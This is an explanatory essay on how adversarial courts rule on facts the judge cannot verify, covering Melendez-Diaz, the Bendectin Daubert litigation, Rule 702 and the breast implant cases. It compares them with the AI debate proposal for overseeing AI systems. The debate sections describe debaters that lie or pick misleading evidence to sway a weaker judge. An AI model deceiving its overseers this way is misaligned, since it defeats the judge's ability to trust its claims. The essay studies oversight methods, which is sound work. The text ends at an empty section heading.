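# How adversarial courts handle factual claims judges cannot verify, and what this offers AI debate

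## Courts, AI debate and facts the judge cannot check

Courts often have to rule on facts that the judge and jury cannot check, such as whether a drug causes birth defects, whether a bullet came from a particular gun, or whether a powder is cocaine. Common-law countries, such as the United States, England and India, handle these questions by having two opposing parties present evidence to a neutral judge or jury. In 2018 three researchers at OpenAI proposed a similar method, called AI debate, for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Courts and AI debate face the same difficulty when a dispute depends on a fact about the world that the judge cannot observe.

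### A powder and a certificate

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), Boston police received a tip in 2001 that a Kmart employee kept leaving work by car and returning soon after. They saw him do this, searched him and found four plastic bags of a substance resembling cocaine. They also arrested the two men in the car, including Luis Melendez-Diaz, and later found 19 more small bags hidden in the police cruiser that had taken all three to the station. At trial, the prosecution offered three sworn certificates from the state laboratory that had analysed the powder, listing the weight of the bags and stating, "The substance was found to contain: Cocaine." The jury convicted Melendez-Diaz.

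The jurors could not tell what the powder was by looking at the bags. They had no way to test it, and most of them could not have read the laboratory's raw data if they had been given it. The certificates gave them nothing to reason with. At the time of trial, Melendez-Diaz did not know which tests the analysts had run, whether those tests were routine, or whether reading the results took skills that the analysts might have lacked. More than seven years after the tests, the Supreme Court still did not know exactly which ones the laboratory had used.

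The Court knew that drug analysis can involve judgment. The majority cited a treatise listing four critical errors that analysts may make with gas chromatography/mass spectrometry, a common technique that separates a mixture and identifies each component by how its molecules break apart. It also cited a 1995 article reporting that crime-laboratory analysts typically ignored the instrument's computerized matching and relied on their own eye. By five votes to four, the Court held that the defendant had a right to question the analysts in person. The justices also could not settle whether the powder was cocaine.

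The jury in this case had no access to the powder's chemistry and no training in the science. A good teacher can help with the lack of training, but explanation cannot give jurors a way to check the chemistry themselves.

### The order of a trial

In an adversarial trial like Melendez-Diaz's, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral fact-finder, either a jury or a judge sitting alone, decides the facts. The judge does not investigate. Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who in 1957 pictured the advocates putting weights into the scales in turn while the judge watches which way the balance tilts.

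The parties therefore start work long before the trial. Their lawyers interview witnesses, inspect documents and visit the scene. Defence lawyers can also hire their own experts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Legal Systems*. An expert witness may give an opinion on a subject the court needs help with. In England, Crown Prosecution Service guidance describes expert evidence as information likely to be outside the experience and knowledge of a judge or jury. An expert there owes a duty to the court that overrides any obligation to the side that instructed them.

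The judge next decides whether each piece of evidence is admissible, meaning that the fact-finder may hear it. The federal rule, reproduced in Indiana University's *Rule 104. Preliminary Questions*, gives the judge this decision and the decision on whether a witness is qualified. Judges often discuss such questions out of the jury's hearing, because jurors cannot easily forget what they have heard. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Courts and What They Do*, a pamphlet for visitors, gives the example of a witness who testifies that Bill Jones told him about seeing Frank Williams rob a bank. The jury does not normally get to hear this kind of secondhand testimony, which is called hearsay.

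Once evidence is admitted, the fact-finder decides its weight, which is how much it should count. The *Melendez-Diaz* opinion gives a good example. The prosecution must establish the chain of custody, the record of who held an item, when and in what condition, from its collection to its use in court. But a gap in that record normally affects the evidence's weight rather than its admissibility. If the record for a bag of powder omits a night in the storage room, the jury normally hears about both the powder and the gap, and decides how much the evidence should count.

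When evidence is scientific, a judge without scientific training decides whether the expert may testify, and jurors without scientific training then decide whether to believe the testimony. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call it the fundamental paradox of expert evidence that the people who evaluate the testimony know less about the subject than the witness does. They quote a judge who in 1995 described himself and his colleagues as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". The American jurist Learned Hand asked in 1901 how a jury could choose between two statements that both rest on experience foreign to its own, when the expert was called because the jury was not competent to judge. Federal judges have at least had a reference manual on scientific evidence since 1994. Its fourth edition came out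 on December 31, 2025, according to the law firm Dechert's briefing *New Manual on Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts*.

At trial, each side makes an opening statement. The prosecution, or the plaintiff in a civil case, then calls its witnesses, and the defence follows with its own. The lawyer who called a witness asks questions first, in direct examination. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines, looking for gaps, mistakes and reasons to doubt, and each lawyer may have one more turn. The majority in *Melendez-Diaz* expected cross-examination to expose analysts who were dishonest, badly trained or poor in judgment. It also accepted that there might be other, sometimes better, ways to check a forensic test. The obvious one is to run the test again, but the Court pointed out that nobody can repeat an autopsy or a breathalyzer test, and that laboratories have often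 lost specimens or let them degrade.

After closing arguments, the judge explains the law and the fact-finder decides the case under two rules. The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact is not established, and the standard of proof determines how sure the fact-finder must be. In an American criminal trial, the government carries the burden and must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the plaintiff carries the burden and must show only that the claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. English judges tell criminal juries that they must be "sure". *Are you sure?*, by McKeown, Keane and Stares, reports a survey that points to a serious risk that jurors take this to mean absolutely certain.

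These rules allow a court to reach a verdict without knowing the answer. If a jury cannot tell whether the powder is cocaine, the prosecution loses. But how much protection this gives depends on what counts as proof. Massachusetts law treated the laboratory's certificate as prima facie evidence of what the powder was, so a jury could accept the certificate if nothing contradicted it. A defendant who does not know which tests the laboratory ran has little basis for contradicting it.

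More than 90 percent of federal criminal defendants plead guilty, according to the U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*, so the typical laboratory report is never tested by cross-examination. In those cases, any benefit the courtroom provides comes from the prospect of a trial.

Many countries, including France and Italy, start from an inquisitorial model, in which a neutral magistrate directs the investigation and gathers the evidence, and the lawyers mostly respond. UNODC's *Adversarial versus inquisitorial legal systems* (2018), a teaching text from the United Nations drugs and crime office, describes this as an official inquiry into the truth, whereas the adversarial system relies on competition to bring the truth out. Most countries now mix the two. An inquiry depends less on which side has the better lawyer and more on the competence and fairness of one official. But a magistrate who commissions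 a drug test still has to trust the chemist's result.

### Debate between AI systems

Developers can train an AI system by having people rate its behaviour, but this fails when the task is too complicated for people to rate. OpenAI's proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), was to have a second system point out the flaws. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge (here called the debate judge, to distinguish the role from a court judge) decides which system said the most useful true things. One system's win is the other's loss. The debates are mainly for training, and the trained systems can then answer questions without debating.

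"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no further argument that they expect to change the judge's mind. The debaters don't list every consideration about beaches and weather. They follow a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and if both are strong debaters, the path they choose is evidence about the whole tree.

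Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks, and after about 40 rounds only a single number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. The judge needs only some addition and subtraction and this one test to catch an error in a count far too long to do by hand.

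Irving and colleagues described the general result using complexity theory. A judge limited to quick computations who checks a single proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. If the same judge watches an ideally played debate, they can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class. It covers everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach it. With human judges, the method depends on what they called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They wrote that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

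OpenAI's 2018 post *AI safety via debate*, which announced the paper, likened the debaters to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury. The paper added that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. It also acknowledged limits to the comparison. A defence lawyer has a side before the evidence is in, whereas the two AI systems choose their answers and may choose the same one. In debate, exposing a single flaw is supposed to be enough to win, and the researchers worried that human judges would find this unnatural. In a rough counterpart to the burden of proof, they wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, provided that the debater can also show why ignorance is justified.

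### What the last claim is about

The prime-counting debate ends in a leaf claim, a statement that the debaters do not break down further and that the judge must accept or reject. "This number is prime" is a convenient leaf claim because the judge can check it without trusting anyone.

A judge can sometimes check a leaf without understanding it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A person who has never met these terms can still see whether the conclusion follows from premises that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy and were unsure how well people would do it. It partly makes up for the juror's lack of training, but not for the juror's lack of access to the facts. Irving and colleagues wrote that debating whether a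 coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Their own experiment met this condition. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and a third program judged the debate without seeing the image. The debaters took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. When the judge was shown random pixels instead, it named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters had to commit to an answer in advance, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. A debater could pick misleading pixels but could not invent one. In a companion game, people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They could lie as much as they liked in words, but each could reveal one pixel, and the game depended heavily on the website's guarantee that this pixel was real.

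The trafficking charge over the bags in the police cruiser covered amounts between 14 and 28 grams. Two AI systems could debate whether the 19 bags of cocaine reached 14 grams, before a debate judge who has only their statements. The first system lists 19 weights and gives a total of 15.2 grams. If the second objects that the weights do not add up to 15.2, the judge can settle the debate by adding them. But the second system might accept the sum and dispute the weight of bag seven, which the list puts at 1.9 grams. It says the scale read 0.4, which would bring the total down to 13.7. The first system replies that the laboratory's worksheet has 1.9, and the second answers that the analyst copied that figure from another case.

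The debate has narrowed as its designers intended, from a pile of bags to one number on a worksheet, but the judge is no closer to knowing the weight. Seeing the worksheet would help her only if she had reason to trust whoever filled it in and whoever has kept it since. She could ask to hear from the analyst or a second laboratory, but she would then have to decide whether to believe them.

Argument can still help here. A lie about bag seven has to fit with everything else on record, such as the scale's log, the other weights and the amount of powder left over, and an opponent can question each of these until a contradiction appears. In the cat-and-dog game, someone who explained away a cat's green eye as a blade of grass soon had to explain why there was no green above or below it. But a contradiction counts against a liar only if the judge believes the record that the lie contradicts, so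 the debate still needs a pixel that nobody could fake or a source that the judge has good reason to trust.

Some legal scholars doubt that a non-expert can ever have good reason to believe one expert over another when they conflict. Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin* describes sceptics who hold that people without the relevant background lack the basic capacity to judge between experts. If they are right, a jury facing two chemists might as well toss a coin, and a debate judge facing two AI systems is no better off. Yet people rely every day on blood tests and bridge inspections they cannot check, and this usually seems reasonable. Courts have had to work out, case by case and sometimes with disastrous results, what makes it reasonable to rely on a claim one cannot verify.

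## The Bendectin litigation and the test for hearing an expert

The test that American federal judges use to decide whether a jury may hear an expert comes from a lawsuit over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. About 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took it between 1957 and 1982. Two children born with missing or incomplete limbs sued its maker, Merrell Dow, claiming the drug had caused their injuries. Their case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, reached the Supreme Court in 1993.

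No doctor could find the cause by examining the children. Limb defects of this kind occur in fewer than one birth in 1,000, but they occur even when the mother never took the drug, and most birth defects have no known cause. In the appeals court's later ruling, reproduced in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), Judge Alex Kozinski explained that scientists could not reconstruct how any chemical stunts a limb. Statistical proof was still possible. If 50 strangers eat at the same restaurant and fall ill that night, for example, we can blame the food even if nobody kept a sample.

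### One expert against eight

Merrell Dow relied on one expert, the epidemiologist Steven Lamm, who had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients. None of the studies had found that Bendectin caused birth defects. The families offered eight experts with impressive qualifications. Some relied on animal experiments, and others on the drug's chemical resemblance to substances suspected of causing defects. A third group had reanalysed data from published human studies and reported a statistical link that the original researchers had not found, but had not published the reanalysis.

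The experts who testified favoured the families eight to one, so a jury that counted them would have got the balance of scientific opinion backwards. Lawyers choose experts for what they will say. According to the 1995 ruling, apart from a small group who testified for Bendectin plaintiffs, no scientist appeared to have concluded that the drug causes limb defects.

The trial judge granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when one side lacks evidence that could support a verdict in its favour, so no jury heard these experts. The appeals court agreed, using a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court in Washington refused to hear an expert on an early lie detector based on blood pressure because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. A judge can apply *Frye* without understanding the technique, by finding out what specialists think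 of it. The drawback is that a new method may be sound for years before most specialists accept it.

The Supreme Court held in 1993 that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had replaced *Frye*. Judges now had to act as gatekeepers and satisfy themselves that an expert's testimony was both reliable and relevant. The Court offered some factors for judging reliability, which the official notes to the rule on experts, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 28, Appendix* (2023), count as five:

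- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so? If no result could count against a theory, a judge has no objective way to assess it.
- Have other scientists reviewed the work, and has a journal published it? Reviewers may catch mistakes. Kozinski thought they might well have caught the "more glaring arithmetical errors" that plaintiffs' experts had made in other Bendectin cases.
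- How often does the technique give a wrong answer?
- Are there standards that control how people use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it? The old *Frye* test survived as one factor among several.

The Court did not intend these factors as a checklist, and they do not fit every kind of evidence. Kozinski pointed out that it makes little sense to ask for the error rate of a rereading of other people's studies. He also asked how a judge should decide what error rate is acceptable, and what to make of a method that only the party's own experts have tested.

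### What the appeals court looked for

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to apply the new test. Kozinski's description of judges as "largely untrained in science" comes from the appeals court's ruling, where he also said that he and his colleagues would take a deep breath and proceed. They looked for signs of good science that a person without scientific training could recognise.

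The judges were most persuaded by research that an expert had done before anyone hired them to testify. A scientist with findings already on record has less room to tailor them to a client, and usually only a few scientists work on any one subject, so lawyers have fewer experts to choose from. None of the families' experts claimed to have studied Bendectin and limb defects before joining this or a related case. The other main thing the court looked for was peer review. After more than a decade of Bendectin lawsuits, none of these experts had published their work on the drug in a scientific journal, although one of them had written 125 formal papers on other subjects.

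Failing both, an expert could explain exactly how they had reached their conclusion and cite an outside source, such as a textbook or journal article, to show that at least a recognised minority of scientists worked that way. The families' experts offered only their qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances that the methods were sound. One of them, Dr. Palmer, was willing to say that Bendectin had caused both children's injuries. He had looked at medical records that apparently showed when the mothers took the drug, but he did not explain how he had ruled out every other cause.

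The strength of this approach is that anyone can check whether an expert published a study or began it before the lawsuit. The Bendectin experts did badly on both, and the court's result is supported by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's approval in 2013 of a morning sickness pill with the same two active ingredients as Bendectin. But publication and timing are only indirect signs of reliability. Kozinski exempted fields such as fingerprint analysis from the question about independent research, because those fields exist largely to serve law enforcement. The exemption makes sense, since a fingerprint examiner would be unlikely to pass, but it means that the court's preferred safeguard does not apply to the experts prosecutors use most.

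### Doubling the risk

Kozinski thought that some of the families' experts might be able to fix their explanations of their methods. He still ruled against the families because most of the experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" these children's defects. California law required the families to prove that it more likely than not had caused them.

The court translated this requirement into a relative risk, or RR, greater than 2. RR is the rate of a condition among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who were not. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 children whose mothers did not take a drug have a limb defect. If the drug has an RR of 1.3, then 130 of every 100,000 exposed children have one. The drug accounts for the extra 30, which is 23 percent of the 130. If the RR is 2, the drug accounts for 100 of the 200 cases, or exactly half. In general, the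 drug causes (RR − 1)/RR of the exposed cases, which exceeds one half only when RR is greater than 2.

The court therefore required evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. None of the families' epidemiologists claimed this. An expert in another Bendectin case had calculated a relative risk above 2, but Kozinski called his method demonstrably faulty, and the families did not offer his analysis.

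Kozinski admitted that the rule would produce unjust results. If each of the 17.5 million women had one child, about 17,500 of the children would have had limb defects even without the drug. With an RR of 1.3, the drug would have injured another 5,250, and none of them could recover damages on the statistics alone. With an RR of 2.1, it would have injured another 19,250, and all 36,750 affected children could recover, including the 17,500 whose defects the drug did not cause. Kozinski thought some unfairness was inevitable when courts have only probabilities to rely on.

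The formula assumes that the studies measured RR correctly and that the mothers who took the drug were otherwise similar to those who did not. Chance alone makes the first assumption unreliable when the defect is rare. In a study of 5,000 exposed births, researchers would expect about five cases if the drug had no effect, and an RR of 1.3 would add only one or two. The formula also treats each plaintiff as an average member of the exposed group. Kozinski allowed for exceptions, such as a woman who smokes but does not drink, when both habits raise the risk of some birth defect.

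In an invented example of how her case could work, 10 births in 10,000 have the defect among women who neither smoke nor drink. Smoking adds 15 cases per 10,000, drinking adds 40, and half of smokers and half of non-smokers drink. Non-smokers then average 30 cases and smokers 45, an RR of 1.5. But among women who don't drink, smokers have 25 cases and non-smokers 10, an RR of 2.5. A plaintiff who does not drink would fail the court's test with the RR of 1.5 but pass it with the RR of 2.5. The Bendectin families' experts had not tried to show that the children differed from the people in the studies.

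Epidemiologists have a deeper objection, which Sander Greenland set out in *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and Doubling Dose* (1999). The formula counts only the extra cases, but a drug may also cause cases that would have happened anyway. At an RR of 1.3, 100 of the 130 children with defects would have had one from some other cause without the drug. If the drug did the damage first in 40 of those 100, it caused 70 of the 130 cases, or 54 percent, while the RR stayed at 1.3. Counting cases cannot show how many children are in this position. The formula therefore tends to give a minimum for the probability that the drug caused a given case, but courts have treated that minimum as the probability itself.

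Courts kept using the threshold. In a later California case about the diabetes drug Actos and bladder cancer, quoted by Schachtman Law, the court cited Kozinski's ruling and found that the studies met the threshold, with risk ratios between 2.54 and 6.97. Under the formula, the drug would account for 61 to 86 percent of the cancers among people who took it.

### Joiner, Kumho Tire and the present rule

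The Supreme Court returned to the subject twice, first in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given huge doses. The Court had said in *Daubert* that judges should look only at methods, not conclusions. It now accepted that the two are "not entirely distinct", and that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. It also told appeals courts to overturn such decisions only for an abuse of discretion. Two trial judges can therefore rule in opposite ways on similar testimony, and both rulings can be upheld on appeal.

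In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert had inspected a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The Court extended the gatekeeping duty to every kind of expert, including those who rely on experience, and required the same intellectual rigour in the courtroom as in the expert's ordinary work. It also noted that general acceptance within a field does not show that the field is reliable, since astrologers generally accept the principles of astrology.

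The rulemakers wrote these ideas into Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 2000 and amended it again on December 1, 2023. The party offering a qualified expert must now show the judge that it is more likely than not that four things are true:

- the expert's knowledge will help the fact-finder;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
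- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The "more likely than not" standard applies here to whether the opinion is reliable, and a reliable opinion can still be wrong. Two experts may use respected methods and reach opposite conclusions, and the judge may let the jury hear both even though at least one must be wrong.

Before the 2023 amendment, the party offering an expert already had the burden of showing that the testimony was admissible. But the text of the rule did not say so, and many judges had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, reports that the committee wondered whether it made sense to tell judges, in effect, that it had meant what it said the first time. It eventually put the standard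 into the rule itself. Some questions still go to the jury. For example, the official notes say that once the judge finds an expert has read enough studies to support an opinion, the expert's failure to read every study affects only how much weight the jury gives the testimony.

### Appeals courts since the amendment

Each federal appeals court, or circuit, sets precedent for the trial courts beneath it, and in 2025 several circuits became stricter about admitting expert testimony. The Eighth Circuit had repeated for decades that the factual basis of an expert's opinion generally affects its credibility, not its admissibility. It changed course in *Sprafka v. Medical Device Business Services*, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that favours strict gatekeeping. One trial judge had described the Ninth Circuit as unusually tolerant of "shaky expert opinions",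 but in *Engilis v. Monsanto* it upheld that judge's exclusion of a causation expert, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). In *EcoFactor v. Google*, the full Federal Circuit found a damages expert unreliable and reversed the refusal to give Google a new trial on damages, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *New rule 702 decisions, legislation improve expert evidence standards*.

In *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026) put the number of circuits that now apply the amendment as the rulemakers intended at "arguably" ten. They prepared the count for an association of defence lawyers, who usually gain when judges exclude plaintiffs' experts. Some decisions have gone against defendants. In *Barry v. DePuy Synthes*, a Federal Circuit panel voted two to one to reverse the exclusion of two experts. Jenner & Block criticised the decision for blurring the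 line between judge and jury, in *A Recent Federal Circuit Decision Has Clouded the District Court's Gatekeeping Role*. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Union Carbide's challenge to the standard for admitting experts in a Fourth Circuit decision (Mealey's, *High Court Refuses To Hear Challenge To Expert Ruling*, 2026).

The most detailed recent decision, *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co.*, is about another drug taken in pregnancy. Families claimed that acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol, had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children exposed to it before birth. The trial judge, Denise Cote, excluded all five of their experts. On July 13, 2026, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled that she should have admitted three of them. The ruling revived more than 500 lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *US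 Appeals Court Revives Hundreds of Private Lawsuits Linking Tylenol to Autism* (2026).

The ruling centred on Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health. He had used a Bradford Hill analysis, a standard set of considerations for judging whether a statistical association is causal, and assessed autism and ADHD together. Judge Cote thought this unreliable because doctors diagnose the two conditions by different criteria. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, the appeals judges answered that epidemiologists routinely combine outcomes outside litigation and that Baccarelli had explained his choice. A jury might find his analysis unconvincing for the reasons Judge Cote gave, but that did not make it inadmissible. Preferring one study to another for a coherent scientific reason was not cherry-picking either.

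The court still upheld the exclusion of two experts. One had not properly weighed the Bradford Hill considerations. The other had not adequately explained how he got his proposed threshold of 28 days' exposure from the studies, according to Carlson Attorneys' *Second Circuit Reopens the Door for Tylenol Plaintiffs Seeking Answers*. The court did not decide whether acetaminophen causes either condition, and it later refused to rehear the case, as Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits* reported.

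David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, criticized the appeals court's decision in *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision* (Reason, 2026). He wrote that the judges had relied on cases from before the amendments and had given Judge Cote's decision too little deference. His main complaint was that they described gatekeeping as keeping out "junk science", when much testimony is unreliable without being junk and the rule requires the party offering it to show that it is reliable. He seems right about the rule's text. But he also said he could not tell whether Judge Cote was correct on the science, and the appeals judges, like him, were not epidemiologists.

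### Did outcomes change?

Gatekeeping may matter less than the amount of debate about it suggests. In a 2001 study for the RAND Corporation, Dixon and Gill examined 399 federal trial-court opinions in civil cases from 1980 to 1999. The share of challenged evidence that judges found unreliable rose after *Daubert* and later fell back. It may have fallen because lawyers stopped offering their weakest experts, which would be a success for the test that doesn't appear in the opinions.

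*Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon, 2005) examined how often defendants moved cases from state courts to federal courts, which use *Daubert*. If defendants believed that *Daubert* protected them better, they should have moved more cases out of states that still used *Frye*. The study found no evidence that the choice of test made a difference. Judges may now examine expert evidence more closely, whichever test their state has adopted.

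The test has had much less effect in criminal cases. Michael Risinger's study *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000) found that civil defendants often succeeded in excluding plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants lost all but 6 of their 67 challenges to the government's experts. Reported cases are not a fair sample, and some of the challenges were surely weak. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain by the quality of the science, because many forensic methods had undergone little testing.

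The 2023 amendment has a similar history. It began with a phone call in 2016 from Eric Lander, a scientist co-chairing a White House review of forensic science, who wanted official standards for forensic testimony. Capra found forensic experts overstating their conclusions in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases he collected. He drafted a separate rule that would have required studies showing that a forensic method is accurate and proof that the witness can apply it. The committee rejected both this rule and an explicit ban on overstatement, which the Department of Justice opposed. Under the official notes, forensic experts should now avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and judges should obtain an estimate of its error rate where possible. Capra called the outcome subtle and said that "subtle rulemaking is problematic".

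### Judges without scientific training

The official notes justify gatekeeping because jurors may lack specialised knowledge, but most judges lack it too. Scott Brewer, in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), argued that a non-expert who must choose between disagreeing scientists ends up relying on credentials, reputation and manner, which often fail to distinguish between them. He argued that this makes the decision arbitrary, and that a litigant is entitled to a better one. He proposed that someone with scientific training make the decision instead. Dillon again questioned judges' competence in 2018.

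*Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), a survey of 400 state trial judges by Gatowski and colleagues, gives the objection some support. About nine in ten judges approved of the gatekeeping role. But when asked to explain the *Daubert* factors, only about 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a test must be able to prove a scientific claim wrong. Only 4 percent clearly understood error rates, though most could explain peer review and general acceptance. The survey is 25 years old, and a judge who cannot define a term on request may still use it sensibly when two sets of lawyers explain it.

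In an experiment closer to the actual task, published in 2000, Kovera and McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study that an expert wanted to present. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws did not reliably affect whether the judges would admit the evidence. No opposing lawyer was there to point out the flaws, so the experiment measured what judges notice unaided.

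Defenders of *Daubert* reply that a judge can check an expert's method without checking the conclusion. No judge could assess the leaf claim "Bendectin caused this defect", so the court in the 1995 ruling asked instead whether the experts had published their work, whether their research predated the lawsuit, and whether they had explained how they reached their conclusions. A debate judge could ask the same questions about a study that an AI system cites. But the method becomes harder to check as the experts get better. In *Rutledge*, whether Baccarelli could combine autism and ADHD was a question about method, and answering it required some knowledge of epidemiology.

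In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Edward Cheng proposed that the fact-finder ask what the relevant scientific community believes and follow it, instead of judging the science. A jury would decide whether scientists think Bendectin causes birth defects, rather than whether it does. This goes further than *Frye*, which left the jury free to reject accepted science once an expert had testified. The rule suits the Bendectin case very well, since eight hired experts would have had to admit that almost nobody outside the litigation agreed with them.

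Cheng's rule suits other cases less well. Judge Cote found no generally accepted conclusion that acetaminophen causes autism or ADHD, so the Tylenol families would probably lose under the rule while the research continues, even if they are right. Someone must also choose which community to ask, and the astrology problem returns if a court asks only the people who make their living from a technique. Scientific consensus can establish that a chemical test works, but no scientific community has a view on what is in a particular bag of powder or whether an analyst carried out the test.

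A more modest answer is to train judges. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, produces the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which explains the law on experts and introduces judges to fields such as statistics and epidemiology. A judge can learn from it what a relative risk is and which errors commonly distort one. That would have helped with the Bendectin reanalysis, which gave no reason for using only some of the available data. A trained judge knows to ask for the reason but may not know whether the answer is a good one. The judge can then appoint an independent expert, as some federal judges did when thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants.

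## The breast implant litigation and experts appointed by the court

In the early 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone-gel breast implants, saying that silicone had caused connective-tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) reports that by October 1999, more than 27,000 federal lawsuits had gone to Sam Pointer, an Alabama judge who managed them before trial. Women had filed about 440,000 more claims under a conditional national settlement.

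As with the Bendectin birth defects, doctors could not find the cause of an illness by examining the patient. Some of the illnesses were also vaguely defined. Plaintiffs in Oregon blamed implants for an "atypical connective tissue disease". Robert Jones, a federal judge there, noted in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996) that it consisted of hundreds of symptoms common in the general population. Both sides hired specialists, who contradicted each other about whether silicone caused the illnesses.

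### Learned Hand's neutral board

In 1901, Learned Hand asked how a jury can choose between experts when it lacks their knowledge, a question that applies directly to this kind of dispute. He thought an expert's job was to supply general truths that jurors lack, such as how fast a certain poison acts, and the jurors' job was to apply them to the case. When two experts state opposite general truths, jurors may resort to judging which witness seems more credible, but Saks (2023) calls this "more of an illusion than a solution". Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, argues that legal scholars have demanded the impossible by expecting each judge or juror to master every science that comes to court.

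Hand pointed out that courts had once relied on jurors with relevant experience, or on skilled people whom judges called in to advise the court. Letting each side call its own experts came later, and he considered it an anomaly. He proposed that an expert or board called by neither side should tell the jury which general propositions applied. The jury would still decide what had happened in the particular case.

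Like Cheng's consensus rule, this remedy suits a general claim such as "silicone implants cause lupus" much better than a claim about one bag of powder.

Federal judges already had the power to do something similar. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to appoint an expert, with or without a request from the parties. The expert must agree to serve and must report any findings to both sides. Either side may question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine the expert at trial. In most civil cases the parties pay, in shares that the judge sets. They can still call their own experts, and the judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the neutral expert. According to *Court-Appointed Expert Panels* (Reisinger, 1998), judges turn to such experts because the parties' own experts may be swayed by money, or because the judges need help with the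 science to decide which expert testimony to admit.

### Four advisers in Oregon

Judge Jones received about 70 of the implant cases for trial in 1996. The manufacturers asked him to exclude all expert testimony that implants caused disease throughout the body. To rule on this under *Daubert*, he appointed four scientists as technical advisers. He used the court's inherent power to seek advice rather than Rule 706 because he wanted the scientists to advise him, not testify to a jury.

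Richard Jones, the judge's first cousin, found the advisers, starting from about 75 names. Jones was a biochemist and former acting president of Oregon Health Sciences University. Lawyers on both sides complained that they had little say in the selection. Rheumatologists, the doctors who treat connective-tissue disease, were hard to recruit. A prominent one had written in the local newspaper that implants did not cause such disease, and most of the others in Oregon had endorsed his statement. A rule against advisers who had taken a public position disqualified them, so the search moved to Seattle.

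In August 1996 the parties' experts testified for four days, one subject a day, and the lawyers, the judge and the advisers all questioned them. Jones did not allow questions about bias or research funding. He then asked the advisers five questions about each expert's work, including whether specialists generally accepted the expert's methods, whether the data were reliable, and whether the methods and data supported the conclusions. Some advisers found the last question confusing, because lawyers had also urged them to consider only methods. In their own work they did not separate methods from conclusions, and the Supreme Court accepted much the same point in *Joiner* a year later.

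Three advisers found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The fourth, the epidemiologist Merwyn Greenlick, thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally reasoned as others in their field do. Jones still excluded their testimony as unreliable. He held that none of the 16 epidemiological studies they relied on showed a relative risk high enough to prove causation under Oregon law.

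Choosing the advisers and getting their reports took about four months and cost about $76,000. Jones ruled in December 1996 but delayed the effect of his ruling until a national panel had reported. The cases then settled, so no appeals court reviewed what he had done.

### The national science panel

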